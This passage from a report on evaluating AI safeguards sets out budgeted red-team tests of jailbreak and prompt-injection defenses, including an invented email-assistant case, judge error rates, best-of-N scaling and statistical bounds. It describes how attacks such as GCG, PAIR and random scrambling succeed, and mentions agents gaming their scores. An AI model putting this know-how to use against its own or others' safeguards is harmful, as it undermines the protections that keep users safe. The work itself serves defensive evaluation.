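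The change in tools explains part of this jump, because the participants had chatbots and the later test used agents that could act on their own. The challenges also had no defenders who might notice an attack. Even so, a task that a novice could hardly complete at any price came to cost almost nothing within about a year. In METR's terms, the expenditure needed to reach a fixed score can go from infinite to small with one new model, so an author can't anticipate the change by dividing last year's figure by ten.

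A stated budget also becomes outdated as new attack methods are published. Later attackers can build on those methods, so even with the same agent and the same money they get further. Ten thousand training steps or 200 expert hours is a more stable description of a test than a dollar amount, but what an attacker can achieve with them still changes.

### A filled-in statement

The statement below is for the email assistant described at the start of this report. Its figures are invented, except for the yearly fall in prices and the attacker categories. It is mainly meant to let a reader who disagrees with one choice change that line and see how the result changes.

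| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | At this budget, attackers have at most a 10% chance of finding an email that makes the assistant forward a private message in more than 1% of test mailboxes |
| System | Email assistant 2.4, with its input filter and the settings customers receive |
| Expert hours | 200 in total, including reading and planning, by two testers who have each published attacks on language models; $30,000 at $150 an hour |
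| Agent model and tools | Agent X 3.1 in a coding tool that can run programs and search the web, with no refusals to write test attacks |
| Agent tokens | 400 million, including failed runs; $2,000 at list price |
| Compute for experiments | 500 H100-hours, or about 6 × 10²⁰ operations at 34% of peak speed; $2,000 at $4 an hour |
| Queries to the target | 20,000 emails to a test copy of the complete assistant, with no rate limits or account bans |
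| Elapsed time | Three weeks, with no changes to the assistant |
| Access level | White-box access to the model and the filter; stand-in models allowed |
| Knowledge of the defense | Full source code and design documents, but not the test mailboxes |
| Library of earlier methods | The 33 published methods used in *Claudini*, its released algorithms, and public prompt-injection collections as of November 1, 2026 |
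| Date | November 9 to 27, 2026, at prices on November 9 |
| Total research budget | $34,000 |
| Execution budget | One email per mailbox, at under 10 cents each |
| Attackers covered | A lone novice with less than $30,000, and RAND's OC1 and OC2 |
| Attackers not covered | OC3 and above, insiders, groups that pool more than $34,000, and anyone using a method published after November 1 |
| Aging | If prices fall 5 to 10 times a year, the $4,000 of agent time and computing will cost $400 to $800 in November 2027; a new agent could lower the cost further or replace the two experts |

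## Running an evaluation to that budget

Once the developer has written down the attacker's budget, testers have to use all of it to attack the defense. They need a defense and a scoring method that don't change during the evaluation, and an attacker as capable as the one described in the statement. Many mistakes make the defense look stronger than it is, because an attack that fails through a tester's error looks like one that the defense stopped.

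Parts of the procedure are old. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues contains a checklist for testing image classifiers and a warning not to follow it mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item and some of the strongest defenses of the time did not. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes a broader process for AI products. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. An evaluation to a stated budget supplies part of that evidence.

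### Freeze the defense and fix the targets

Testers should start only when the defense is complete, because, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out, an adaptive attack needs a finished target. If the developer then changes the filter, the result applies only to the old version, and the testers need a new attack.

Companies update many hosted models without telling testers, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Sending the same few dozen prompts every day helps to catch these updates, since a sudden shift in the answers suggests that the system has changed. The version tested should also match what customers receive. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends separate results for each major configuration, because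 a company may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms.

Account bans are hard to include in an evaluation because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues therefore lets its red team keep their accounts, but tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, which determines how much time to add.

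The testers must also define success in advance. For the email assistant, a program can check whether a private message reached the stranger. Answers to forbidden requests are harder to score. Clymer and colleagues have specialists write a representative set of requests, then grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards. An attack that gets the model to comply but answer badly therefore scores low.

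As in *Claudini*, the attacker may practice on development targets but must not see the held-out targets used for the final score. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training agents to resist prompt injection, went further and took the two sets from different benchmarks. It trained on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and ran its strongest attacks on 40 other pairs. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, an article for Help Net Security, explains that the researchers picked these 40 from tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected model. Success rates on them therefore don't show how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

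### Equip the attacker

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because others may find approaches that the testers missed. An attacking agent's result likewise depends on its prompts and tools. The UK AI Security Institute notes that new agent frameworks and ways of drawing out a model's abilities can reveal capabilities that earlier tests did not.

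When an agent's prompts or tools are weak, the logs often show it refusing to write attacks, repeating a command that keeps failing, or giving up with most of its budget unspent. Testers should look for these problems on a practice defense, try several prompts and sets of tools there, and keep the best. An attacker can reuse this preparation against many targets, so the report should list its cost separately.

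The developer should give the evaluators a working copy of the defense. Carlini and colleagues mention that the researchers who examined nine defenses in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them. At that ratio, a budget of 200 expert hours would leave only 33 for the attack. Their guide recommends releasing the code, the exact model and a single command that runs the whole defense.

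Outside testers often have less access, information or time than the threat model gives the attacker. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that all three are frequently limited, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The published result should therefore state what the testers had. He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defense works, but the two adaptive attacks in their tests used standard prompts with no information about the defense, and a model with only 4 billion parameters rewrote the injections. The success rates of 0 to 10% against their trained agents therefore apply to a weaker attacker than the one in their threat model.

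### Run a positive control

A positive control is a test on a case where the right answer is known. Here, the testers give the same attacker, with the same budget, a defense that others have already broken. If the attacker fails to break that defense too, its failure against the new one is little evidence that the new one is robust.

Carlini and colleagues recommended two such checks in 2019: attacking the same model with its defense removed, and trying any new attack on defenses that are known or designed to be weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues developed a standard control for image classifiers. They replace the network's last layer with one trained to separate slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered as much as the rules allow. The modified classifier gives the heavily altered copies a different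 label from the original image, so each is a successful attack, and a sound evaluation should find one. They also try a similar number of random alterations, because a control that random guessing can pass is too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this control to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. A defense whose evaluation fails this control may still be strong, but that evaluation can't show it.

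The results in *PIPETTE* show how much a control affects their interpretation. The paper uses two search attacks, TAP and GENETIC, which work much like the one in the twelve-defense study. Each could make about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked.

| Model | Search | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GENETIC | 7 | 1 |
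| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GENETIC | 28 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TAP | 20 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GENETIC | 37 | 4 |

Llama's score of zero is the best in the table, but it is weak evidence because TAP rarely succeeded against that model even before training. The fall from 37 to 4 on GPT-OSS-20B is much more informative.

Success against an undefended control model shows that the equipment works, but not that the attacker can beat a good defense. A better control is a defense that earlier attackers broke at roughly the stated budget. Testers should remove the published attack from the library, or the agent may copy it. Even then, the agent's model may have seen the attack in training. Planting a new weakness avoids both problems, but testers must make it neither obvious nor impossible to find.

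### Run several searches to the budget

A single search may fail through bad luck, so testers should run several, each with the full budget, its own people or agents, and no shared notes or files. They should also vary the method. Carlini and colleagues warn that many nearly identical attacks add little. On GPT-OSS-20B, a tester who used only TAP would have found about half as many vulnerable tasks as one who used GENETIC.

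When the budget runs out, the attacker submits its best attack and stops. If testers allow another week because success seems close, they have tested a larger budget. Testers should record the best development score at regular intervals so that readers can see how much a larger budget might have helped. If the score was still improving when the search stopped, the result is valid for that budget, but an attacker with a slightly larger one might succeed.

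The testers then run the submitted attack on the held-out targets, after checking that an agent has not gamed its score.

### Check the judge

Testers usually rely on an automated judge to decide whether a model's answer is harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. One was a purpose-built classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, and the other three were small general-purpose models with a grading prompt. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. The success rates are calculated from Gao's figures.

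| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

Gao did not tune the grading prompt, so the general-purpose models could probably do better. If the testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its count:

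harmful answers = flagged answers × precision / recall

Gao recommends multiplying by precision alone, which removes false alarms but does not add the harmful answers that the judge missed.

Precision measured on one set of answers may be badly wrong for another. In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier flagged 16% of the harmless answers. If only 1% of a well-defended model's answers were harmful and the classifier made errors at the same rates, it would flag about 17% of all answers, and only one flag in 17 would be correct. People therefore need to label a sample of answers from the defended model under test.

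Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found many more false alarms. Human labelers agreed with an automated judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 answers it had flagged as harmful during attacks on four models (the paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance, including the HarmBench classifier, which was right 90% of the time in Gao's test. The difference is partly due to selection, because Schwinn and colleagues left out every answer that the first judge considered safe, including the obvious refusals.

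But a long search selects answers in much the same way. Testers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts, and one attack in this study tried as many as 10,000 times per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, then 1,000 independent attempts produce at least one false success 63% of the time, and a larger budget makes this more likely. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Using more judges is not enough, because in some categories the judges nearly all agreed and were still wrong.

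Judges also miss real successes. When Gao put a polite refusal in front of harmful answers, the general-purpose judges changed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. The classifier almost never changed its verdict, but a string optimized against its weights fooled it in 21 of 30 cases. People should therefore read some of the unflagged answers too. Rando and colleagues also point out that a defense that filters its answers with the same model used as the judge will score perfectly, whatever it lets through.

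### Measure usefulness

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request. When He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate safe behavior on one collection of attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%.

Testers also need to measure how useful the system is during attacks. An agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B completed 64% of ordinary tasks with the detector PromptGuard and 62% without a defense. When the data contained an injection, the agent completed only 26% of users' tasks with PromptGuard, compared with 44% without a defense. PromptGuard discards the whole document if it looks suspicious, including the parts the user needs. GovAI also recommends reporting how often safeguards block harmless requests.

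### Count techniques as well as attacks

Zorz, reporting on the experiments behind *PIPETTE*, warns that an automated red team may find the same injection thousands of times. In those experiments, He and colleagues ran two programs that train a language model to write injections. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked 69% of the 560 training tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the agent on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

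He and colleagues suspect that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both programs encourage variety only in wording, which RL-Hammer could achieve by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection redirects the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies. Another model graded how well these strategies explained a set of new attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's strategies soon leveled off at about 0.2 out of 1, and the score for PISmith's stagnated or declined. A third program, which was rewarded for using new strategies, reached about 0.6.

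The evidence for repetition is stronger than the evidence that it weakens later training. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of four comparisons, but apart from the 19-to-11 result, the differences were one or two tasks out of 40. The collections also differed in size, and language models both identified the strategies and graded them.

Twenty thousand failed attack emails are weak evidence of robustness if they all try the same trick. Testers should report how many techniques they tried, how many worked, and how they grouped the attacks.

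### An invented example

Suppose a team tests the email assistant from the filled-in statement and budgets $34,000 for each search. A search succeeds if its final email extracts a private message from more than 10 of 1,000 held-out mailboxes. A program flags every mailbox that sends the stranger anything, and people check the flags. As a control, the team also tests the assistant's old filter, which outsiders broke for about $25,000, after removing the outsiders' attack from the library.

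| Search | Success on development mailboxes | Held-out mailboxes flagged | Confirmed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter, 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | Failure |
| Old filter, 2 | 0.5% | 3 | 1 | Failure |
| Old filter, 3 (after repair) | 21% | 190 | 183 | Success |
| Old filter, 4 (after repair) | 8% | 71 | 64 | Success |
| New filter, 1 | 0% | 4 | 0 | Failure |
| New filter, 2 | 4% | 12 | 7 | Failure |
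| New filter, 3 | 5% | 31 | 24 | Success |
| New filter, 4 | 0.5% | 6 | 1 | Failure |

After the first two failures on the old filter, the team reads the logs and finds that a tool was cutting off the assistant's longer replies, so the agent could not see why its emails failed. The team repairs the tool, and new testers break the old filter twice. Without the old filter as a control, the team might have tested the new filter with the same faulty tool and reported that nobody could break it.

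The second search on the new filter would have counted as a success without the human check, which found that in five of the 12 flagged mailboxes the assistant had only sent the stranger an ordinary reply. The search had also overfitted the email to the development mailboxes, where it worked 4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the held-out ones. The third search logged 1,400 working emails, which reviewers group into three techniques. With the new filter, the assistant completes 81% of ordinary tasks, and 77% when the mailbox contains an injection. Without the filter, it completes 84% of ordinary tasks.

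The eight searches cost up to $272,000, eight times the budget in the claim. The team reports that attackers broke the new filter in one of four searches. Four searches are too few to determine whether the chance of a break is below 10%. The team also reports the faulty control runs.

### Publish the failures and protect the findings

Readers need to see every search, including those that failed, because the claim is about how often attackers succeed at a given budget. The defense will look stronger than it is if a developer publishes only failed searches, or weaker if an attacker publishes only successful ones.

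Deciding how much of a successful attack to publish is harder. Carlini and colleagues wanted full source code and models released so that others could find mistakes. That is reasonable for an experimental image classifier, but a working jailbreak for a product can help criminals the day it is published. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers show their full justification to relevant third parties and perhaps publish a redacted version. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the institute would publish selected results of its own tests but keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Gao published the code and overall results but no harmful answers, and left the most dangerous categories out of the examples.

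A sensible arrangement is for testers to give the developer the working attack first and agree on a publication date. The public report can state the budget, the controls, the number of searches and the general type of weakness from the start. Testers can publish the attack after the developer has fixed the problem, but dangerous answers should remain permanently accessible only to the people who grade them. An independent reviewer can rerun the withheld attack on the held-out targets so that readers don't have to take the testers' word for the results. Developers can't patch open weights after release, so waiting doesn't make it safe to publish an attack on them.

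Once the developer fixes the weakness, the published result applies only to the old version. The new version needs its own searches, with the old attack added to the library.

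## Turning test results into a number

A curve of risk against spending shows what attackers with different budgets could do, which a success rate at a single budget doesn't. Testers can draw this curve fairly easily for execution costs, because they can run the same attack thousands of times. The curve is much harder to draw for research costs, because a whole search may cost thousands of dollars and yields only one result.

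### Risk against computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues drew risk curves for ten open models and three attacks. The template attack wraps each request in one of eight ready-made texts, chosen at random. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. GCG tries 128 small changes to a suffix at each step and keeps the best. After every attempt, a judge model with 8 billion parameters classifies the answer as harmful or not.

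At about two operations per parameter for each token, one step of each attack costs roughly:

Templates: 2 × N(target) × L(answer) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge)

PAIR: the template cost + 2 × N(attacker) × L(attacker)

GCG: the template cost + 131 × 2 × N(target) × L(prompt)

N is each model's parameter count, L is the number of tokens it processes, and 131 is the 128 candidates plus an allowance of 3 for the gradient. With a 7-billion-parameter target, a 100-token prompt and a 250-token answer, each step of GCG's search takes about 180 trillion operations, while writing the answer takes 3.5 trillion.

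The researchers gave each attack up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests and stopped at the first success. The table shows the compute at which each risk curve reaches 50%, in trillions of operations per request, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before further training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
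| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example answers | Never (31%) | Never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on preferences | 521 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
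| Qwen3 4B | Never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |
| Qwen3 8B, with suffixes from another model | Never (15%) | Not tested | Not tested |

"Never" means only that the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps. GCG normally runs for hundreds.

An attacker who can choose a method needs only the smallest amount of compute in the row, and templates needed the least for all nine models that faced every attack. In SafeRL, a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, the training increased the compute needed for templates and PAIR but greatly reduced it for GCG. An attacker free to choose needed only 16% more compute, an increase from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. The compute needed also varies by kind of request, which the average doesn't show. For the template attack on SafeRL, it varied about fivefold, and requests about cybercrime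 needed much less than requests for harassment. A developer who worries mainly about cybercrime should draw a separate curve for it.

The Tulu results show why testers need the finished model. Training on example answers made the model much more robust, but the two later training stages undid part of the gain.

Reaching 50% success against the 7B version of Qwen2.5 takes 20 times as much computation as against the 0.5B version with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model against attacks that need a lot of computation but hardly against those that need little. Neither ratio is good evidence for this. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step would take about 15 times as much computation even if the model were no more robust. The template ratio is small partly because it includes the judge's computation,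 which is the same for both targets. The 0.5B model needs at most 0.32 trillion operations to write an answer, so even ten attempts would explain only 3.2 of the 8.2 trillion operations counted for templates. An attacker who reads the answers personally doesn't need a judge model. The success rates after ten steps support the conclusion better, since they fall from 99% to 73% for GCG and only from 99% to 94% for templates.

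The absolute figures are also uncertain. The paper puts the judge's input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which by its own formula takes at least 29 trillion operations per verdict. That is more than most of the totals in the template column.

The main limit of these curves is that they count only execution costs. Ehghaghi and colleagues used three published methods without adapting them to any model, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks would probably lower the costs. Even a known method may be cheaper than its curve suggests if the attacker uses it better. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* treats an attack as a choice between using computation to improve a prompt and using it to draw more answers to the same prompt. Adding repeated sampling to existing attacks made them up to 100 times as efficient. A risk curve therefore shows a cost at which an attack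 is known to work, and the minimum cost may be far lower.

### Predicting the effect of more attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues showed how far this can go with best-of-N jailbreaking. The attacker scrambles letters and capitalization at random and sends up to N versions of a request until one works. Success rates climbed steadily with N, roughly according to

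−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N⁻ᵇ

where ASR@N is the attack success rate after N attempts. The values of a and b differed between models and attacks, and Hughes and colleagues had no theory to predict them.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* supplies one, with a method called SABER. It assumes that each harmful request has its own fixed chance θ of succeeding on any attempt, so all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. It also assumes that the values of θ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging over all requests then gives, for large N,

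ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones behind, so the share still unbroken shrinks more and more slowly. A larger α means that it shrinks faster (one sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round).

Testers who have already measured the success rate after a small number of attempts, n, can use a simpler version:

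ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Solving this for N gives Budget@τ, the number of attempts needed to reach success rate τ:

Budget@τ ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Suppose that 100 attempts per request succeed on 60% of requests and that α is 0.4. The predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts is 84%, and Budget@90% is 100 × 4^2.5, or 3,200 attempts. If α were 0.35, Budget@90% would be about 5,250 attempts, so a small error in α greatly changes the estimated budget. Microsoft's free software package *SABER* estimates α and β from test results and does both calculations.

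To check the method, the researchers made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation was off by 12.04 points. It assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate, so it treats a request that resisted 100 attempts as unbreakable. The researchers also used 200 attempts per request to predict Budget@95% in three cases. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

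These predictions are good, but their errors tend to make the model look safer than it is. SABER's estimate was too low in nine of the twelve combinations, and in the worst case it predicted 82.5% when the actual figure was 88.6%. The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in only nine of the twelve. It also implies that every request eventually succeeds. The paper describes a variant in which some requests never succeed, but after 100 failures a tester can't tell whether a request is unbreakable or succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

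SABER also assumes that the attack, the model and the judge stay the same and that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from refusals will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps losing accounts will do worse. Published success rates are a poor substitute for measuring ASR@n on the system itself. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) argues that attacks with top reported rates, such as best-of-N, perform worse than their papers claim, and treats the gap as a problem of randomness.

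### Do rankings change as the budget grows?

The ranking of two attacks can reverse within a few attempts. In the SABER experiments, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes attacked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Based on the fitted curves, it succeeded on about 27% of requests on the first attempt, compared with 15% for random scrambling. By the fifteenth attempt scrambling was ahead, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. Budget@90%, calculated from the paper's figures, is about 800 attempts for scrambling and roughly 350,000 for the trained attacker. The larger number is far outside the tested range and should not be taken literally. Still, a tester who allowed only one attempt per request would have chosen the trained attacker, which is the weaker attack at larger budgets.

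Rankings of models can change too. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 ordinary pretrained image models with a standard gradient method, first for 10 steps and then for 200. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers under the short attack and 8.4% under the long one, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 percentage points between the two. Across all 42 models, the share of correct answers kept under the short attack had almost no correlation with how much that share fell under the long one (rank correlation −0.006).

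The short attack did help predict losses under the long one. Huang and colleagues measured how much further ten steps pushed each model toward a wrong answer than a single step did, scaled by how sensitive the model was to small changes. Models that scored higher on this measure tended to lose more points under the long attack, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Using the measure could save testers money, because the long attacks took 41 processor-hours and the short ones about 2. Seventeen models lost at least 20 points. If testers could retest only 11 models, choosing them by this measure would find 11 of the 17, while choosing by survival rate would find five, about as many as choosing at random.

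Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found much steadier rankings when they varied the number of queries against 30 image models, nearly all with defenses. They raised the number from 4,000 to 12,000 and summarized each model over all sizes of image alteration. The order stayed the same in six of eight comparisons, and the other two had only a tie or small swaps. The order changed a lot when they instead varied the perturbation budget, which limits how far the attacker may alter an image. On one measure of distance, 17 of 20 models trained on small photographs moved by at least five places.

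The two studies are compatible because Scionis and colleagues combined several strong attacks, which had found most weaknesses by 4,000 queries, while ten steps of one attack in the study by Huang and colleagues missed many. Four models trained for robustness in the latter study also scored no lower at 200 steps than at 10. A ranking is therefore more trustworthy once extra attack effort no longer changes the scores. It may still be wrong if all the attacks rely on gradients, as they did in the study by Scionis and colleagues, because a defense that hides its gradients could do well at every budget.

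Testers can stop early if, for example, a new defense already looks worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, because more queries can only reveal more weaknesses. A new defense that looks better after 4,000 queries still needs the remaining tests, because it may fall behind.

All these comparisons only give the attacker more attempts or more steps with existing methods. The order could change again if attackers had time to invent a method for a particular defense.

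### When no search finds a break

Testers can draw the same kind of curve for research by plotting the share of searches that have found a break against the amount spent on each search. Little data is available for such a curve, and even *Claudini* reports only part of the cost.

In the invented email example, one of four searches broke the new filter. Suppose the break came after $21,000 of spending. The curve is then at 0% up to $21,000 and at 25% from there to the full $34,000. With only four searches, the 90% confidence interval for the chance of a break at the full budget is about 1% to 75%.

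If every search fails, the curve stays at zero, but the risk does not. Suppose that breaks arrive at a constant rate of r per hour of research. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). If r were so high that this chance fell below 5%, an empty record would be surprising, so the 95% upper bound on the rate comes from

e^(−rT) = 0.05, which gives r = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

If testers find no break in 1,000 hours, the rate of breaks could still be as high as 0.003 per hour, or one every 333 hours. At that rate, another 10,000 hours would produce 30 breaks on average. The table shows what the bound allows for other amounts of work.

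| Further hours of research after 1,000 empty ones | Highest expected number of breaks | Highest chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 200 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 30 | Almost 100% |

The bound describes a worst case consistent with the test, and doesn't mean that 30 breaks are likely. The true rate may be zero, and the formula N/(N + M) from the discussion of cryptography, which averages over all possible rates, gives a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours.

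A failed search therefore gives good assurance only against attackers who do much less work than the testers did. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 10% chance of success, the testers need about 28 times the attacker's budget. For the email assistant's 200-hour claim, that means about 5,700 hours of testing without a successful attack. If the testers run only whole searches, 29 in a row must fail, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At $34,000 each, these searches would cost nearly $1 million. Searches by agents alone, at $4,000 each, would cost $116,000, but the results would not apply to an attacker who also has two experts.

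### How the bound can fail

The bound assumes a constant rate, which is unrealistic if attackers learn about the defense as they work. If the rate instead grows in proportion to the hours already spent, 1,000 hours without a break would allow up to 360 breaks in the next 10,000 hours, rather than 30. How the testers divided their time also matters. If a break takes at least 300 hours of continuous work by one person, five separate 200-hour searches will never find it, although they also total 1,000 hours. The rate may also jump when someone publishes a new attack method or releases a better agent.

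Variation in skill causes another error. Suppose one expert in ten can break a system in about 10 hours and the other nine never will. The average is 0.01 breaks per hour, more than three times the bound. If every expert broke the system at that rate, 1,000 hours would almost never pass without success. But if five experts work 200 hours each, there is a 59% chance that none of them is the one in ten, and all 1,000 hours will pass without success. Extra hours from the same five people would not help, so the testers should count people instead of hours. Five failures show, with 95% confidence, only that at most 45% of similar experts would succeed in 200 hours.

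The same thing happens with agents, probably more so. A hundred copies of one agent, with the same prompt and library, may all try the same ideas and miss the same weakness. Suppose the testers think there is a 20% chance that the system has a flaw their methods can't find. If they search for 1,000 hours, or a million, and find nothing, that chance is still 20%, because the searches could not have found the flaw even if it existed. The eleven years of failed attempts on SIKE were searches of this kind. More varied searches and controls reduce the problem, but testers can't put a number on what they all overlooked.

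### Reporting searches that ended without a break

A search that stops after 200 hours without success has a result of "more than 200 hours". Statisticians call such a result censored. Suppose three searches find a break after 40 hours, find one after 120 hours, and find nothing in 200. Averaging only the successful searches gives 80 hours, which makes the system look too weak. Treating the failure as a break at 200 hours gives 120, which is still too low. If the rate is constant, the best estimate divides all the hours by the number of breaks:

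(40 + 120 + 200) / 2 = 180 hours per break

This figure is rough because it is based on only two breaks, so the report should also list the three results. If there were no breaks, the formula would divide by zero, so the testers should give the upper bound instead.

The report should also let readers check the assumptions by stating how long each search lasted, who or what carried it out, which searches shared people, agents or notes, and whether the score was still improving at the end. A single total of hours is not enough, because in a bug bounty, for example, it may combine a few long efforts by experts with many short ones by beginners.

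For five failed searches, a report might state the result like this:

> Five testers, each working alone with Agent X 3.1, spent 200 hours each attacking the new defense, and none broke it. If other attackers resemble these five, another 200-hour search has at most a 45% chance of success, with 95% confidence. All five broke the control defense, after 60 to 150 hours. One tester's score on the new defense was still improving at the end. The result does not cover longer searches, other agents or methods published after the test.

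## Using the budget in a safety case

A test may show that evading a safeguard takes 300 hours, but a developer deciding whether to release a system also needs to know how many attackers would give up before then. A paper by Clymer and colleagues describes one way to estimate this for a hypothetical assistant that runs on the developer's own servers. Experts judge how long attackers are willing to work, and a set of formulas called an uplift model combines their judgment with the test results to estimate how much harm the assistant adds. The method is meant to let developers set thresholds for safeguards and base release decisions on them, according to *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, an article by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped write the paper.

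### Measuring the cost of evasion

The red team works through a set of requests that represents a whole harmful project. The developer plots each tester's answered requests against the hours spent evading safeguards. The shape of this evasion-cost curve shows how the tester's effort was split between research and execution. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak gets no answers for a long time and then many at once, while a tester who needs new wording for every request gets answers at a steady rate.

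Clymer and colleagues choose rules that make the safeguards look weaker than they are, so that any errors overstate the risk. The rules let testers start with the easiest requests, split them into parts, and see a score for each answer they submit. A real attacker needs particular answers, often in a particular order, and can't check them as easily. The developer also pays contractors a bonus for success and hires nobody who owns shares in the company, since shareholders gain from a release.

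The developer adds time to a tester's score for each ban. To determine how much, a second team tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts. Some methods are illegal for testers to try, so experts estimate how long those would take an attacker. Suppose a new account takes ten hours to get and the developer would ban an attacker after every 20 answers. Bans then add half an hour per answer. If finding a wording that works takes 2.5 hours, the total is 3 hours per answer.

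If the developer updated the safeguards daily during the test, a tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the first update. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real attacker can use only about three answers a day, so in the test the developer updates the safeguards after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

### The uplift model

The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them to the number of requests a whole project needs. Uplift, U, is the expected yearly damage with the protected assistant minus the expected yearly damage with no assistant:

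U = R(protected) − R(none)

R(protected) = a × D × ∫ p_protected(t) f(t) dt

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

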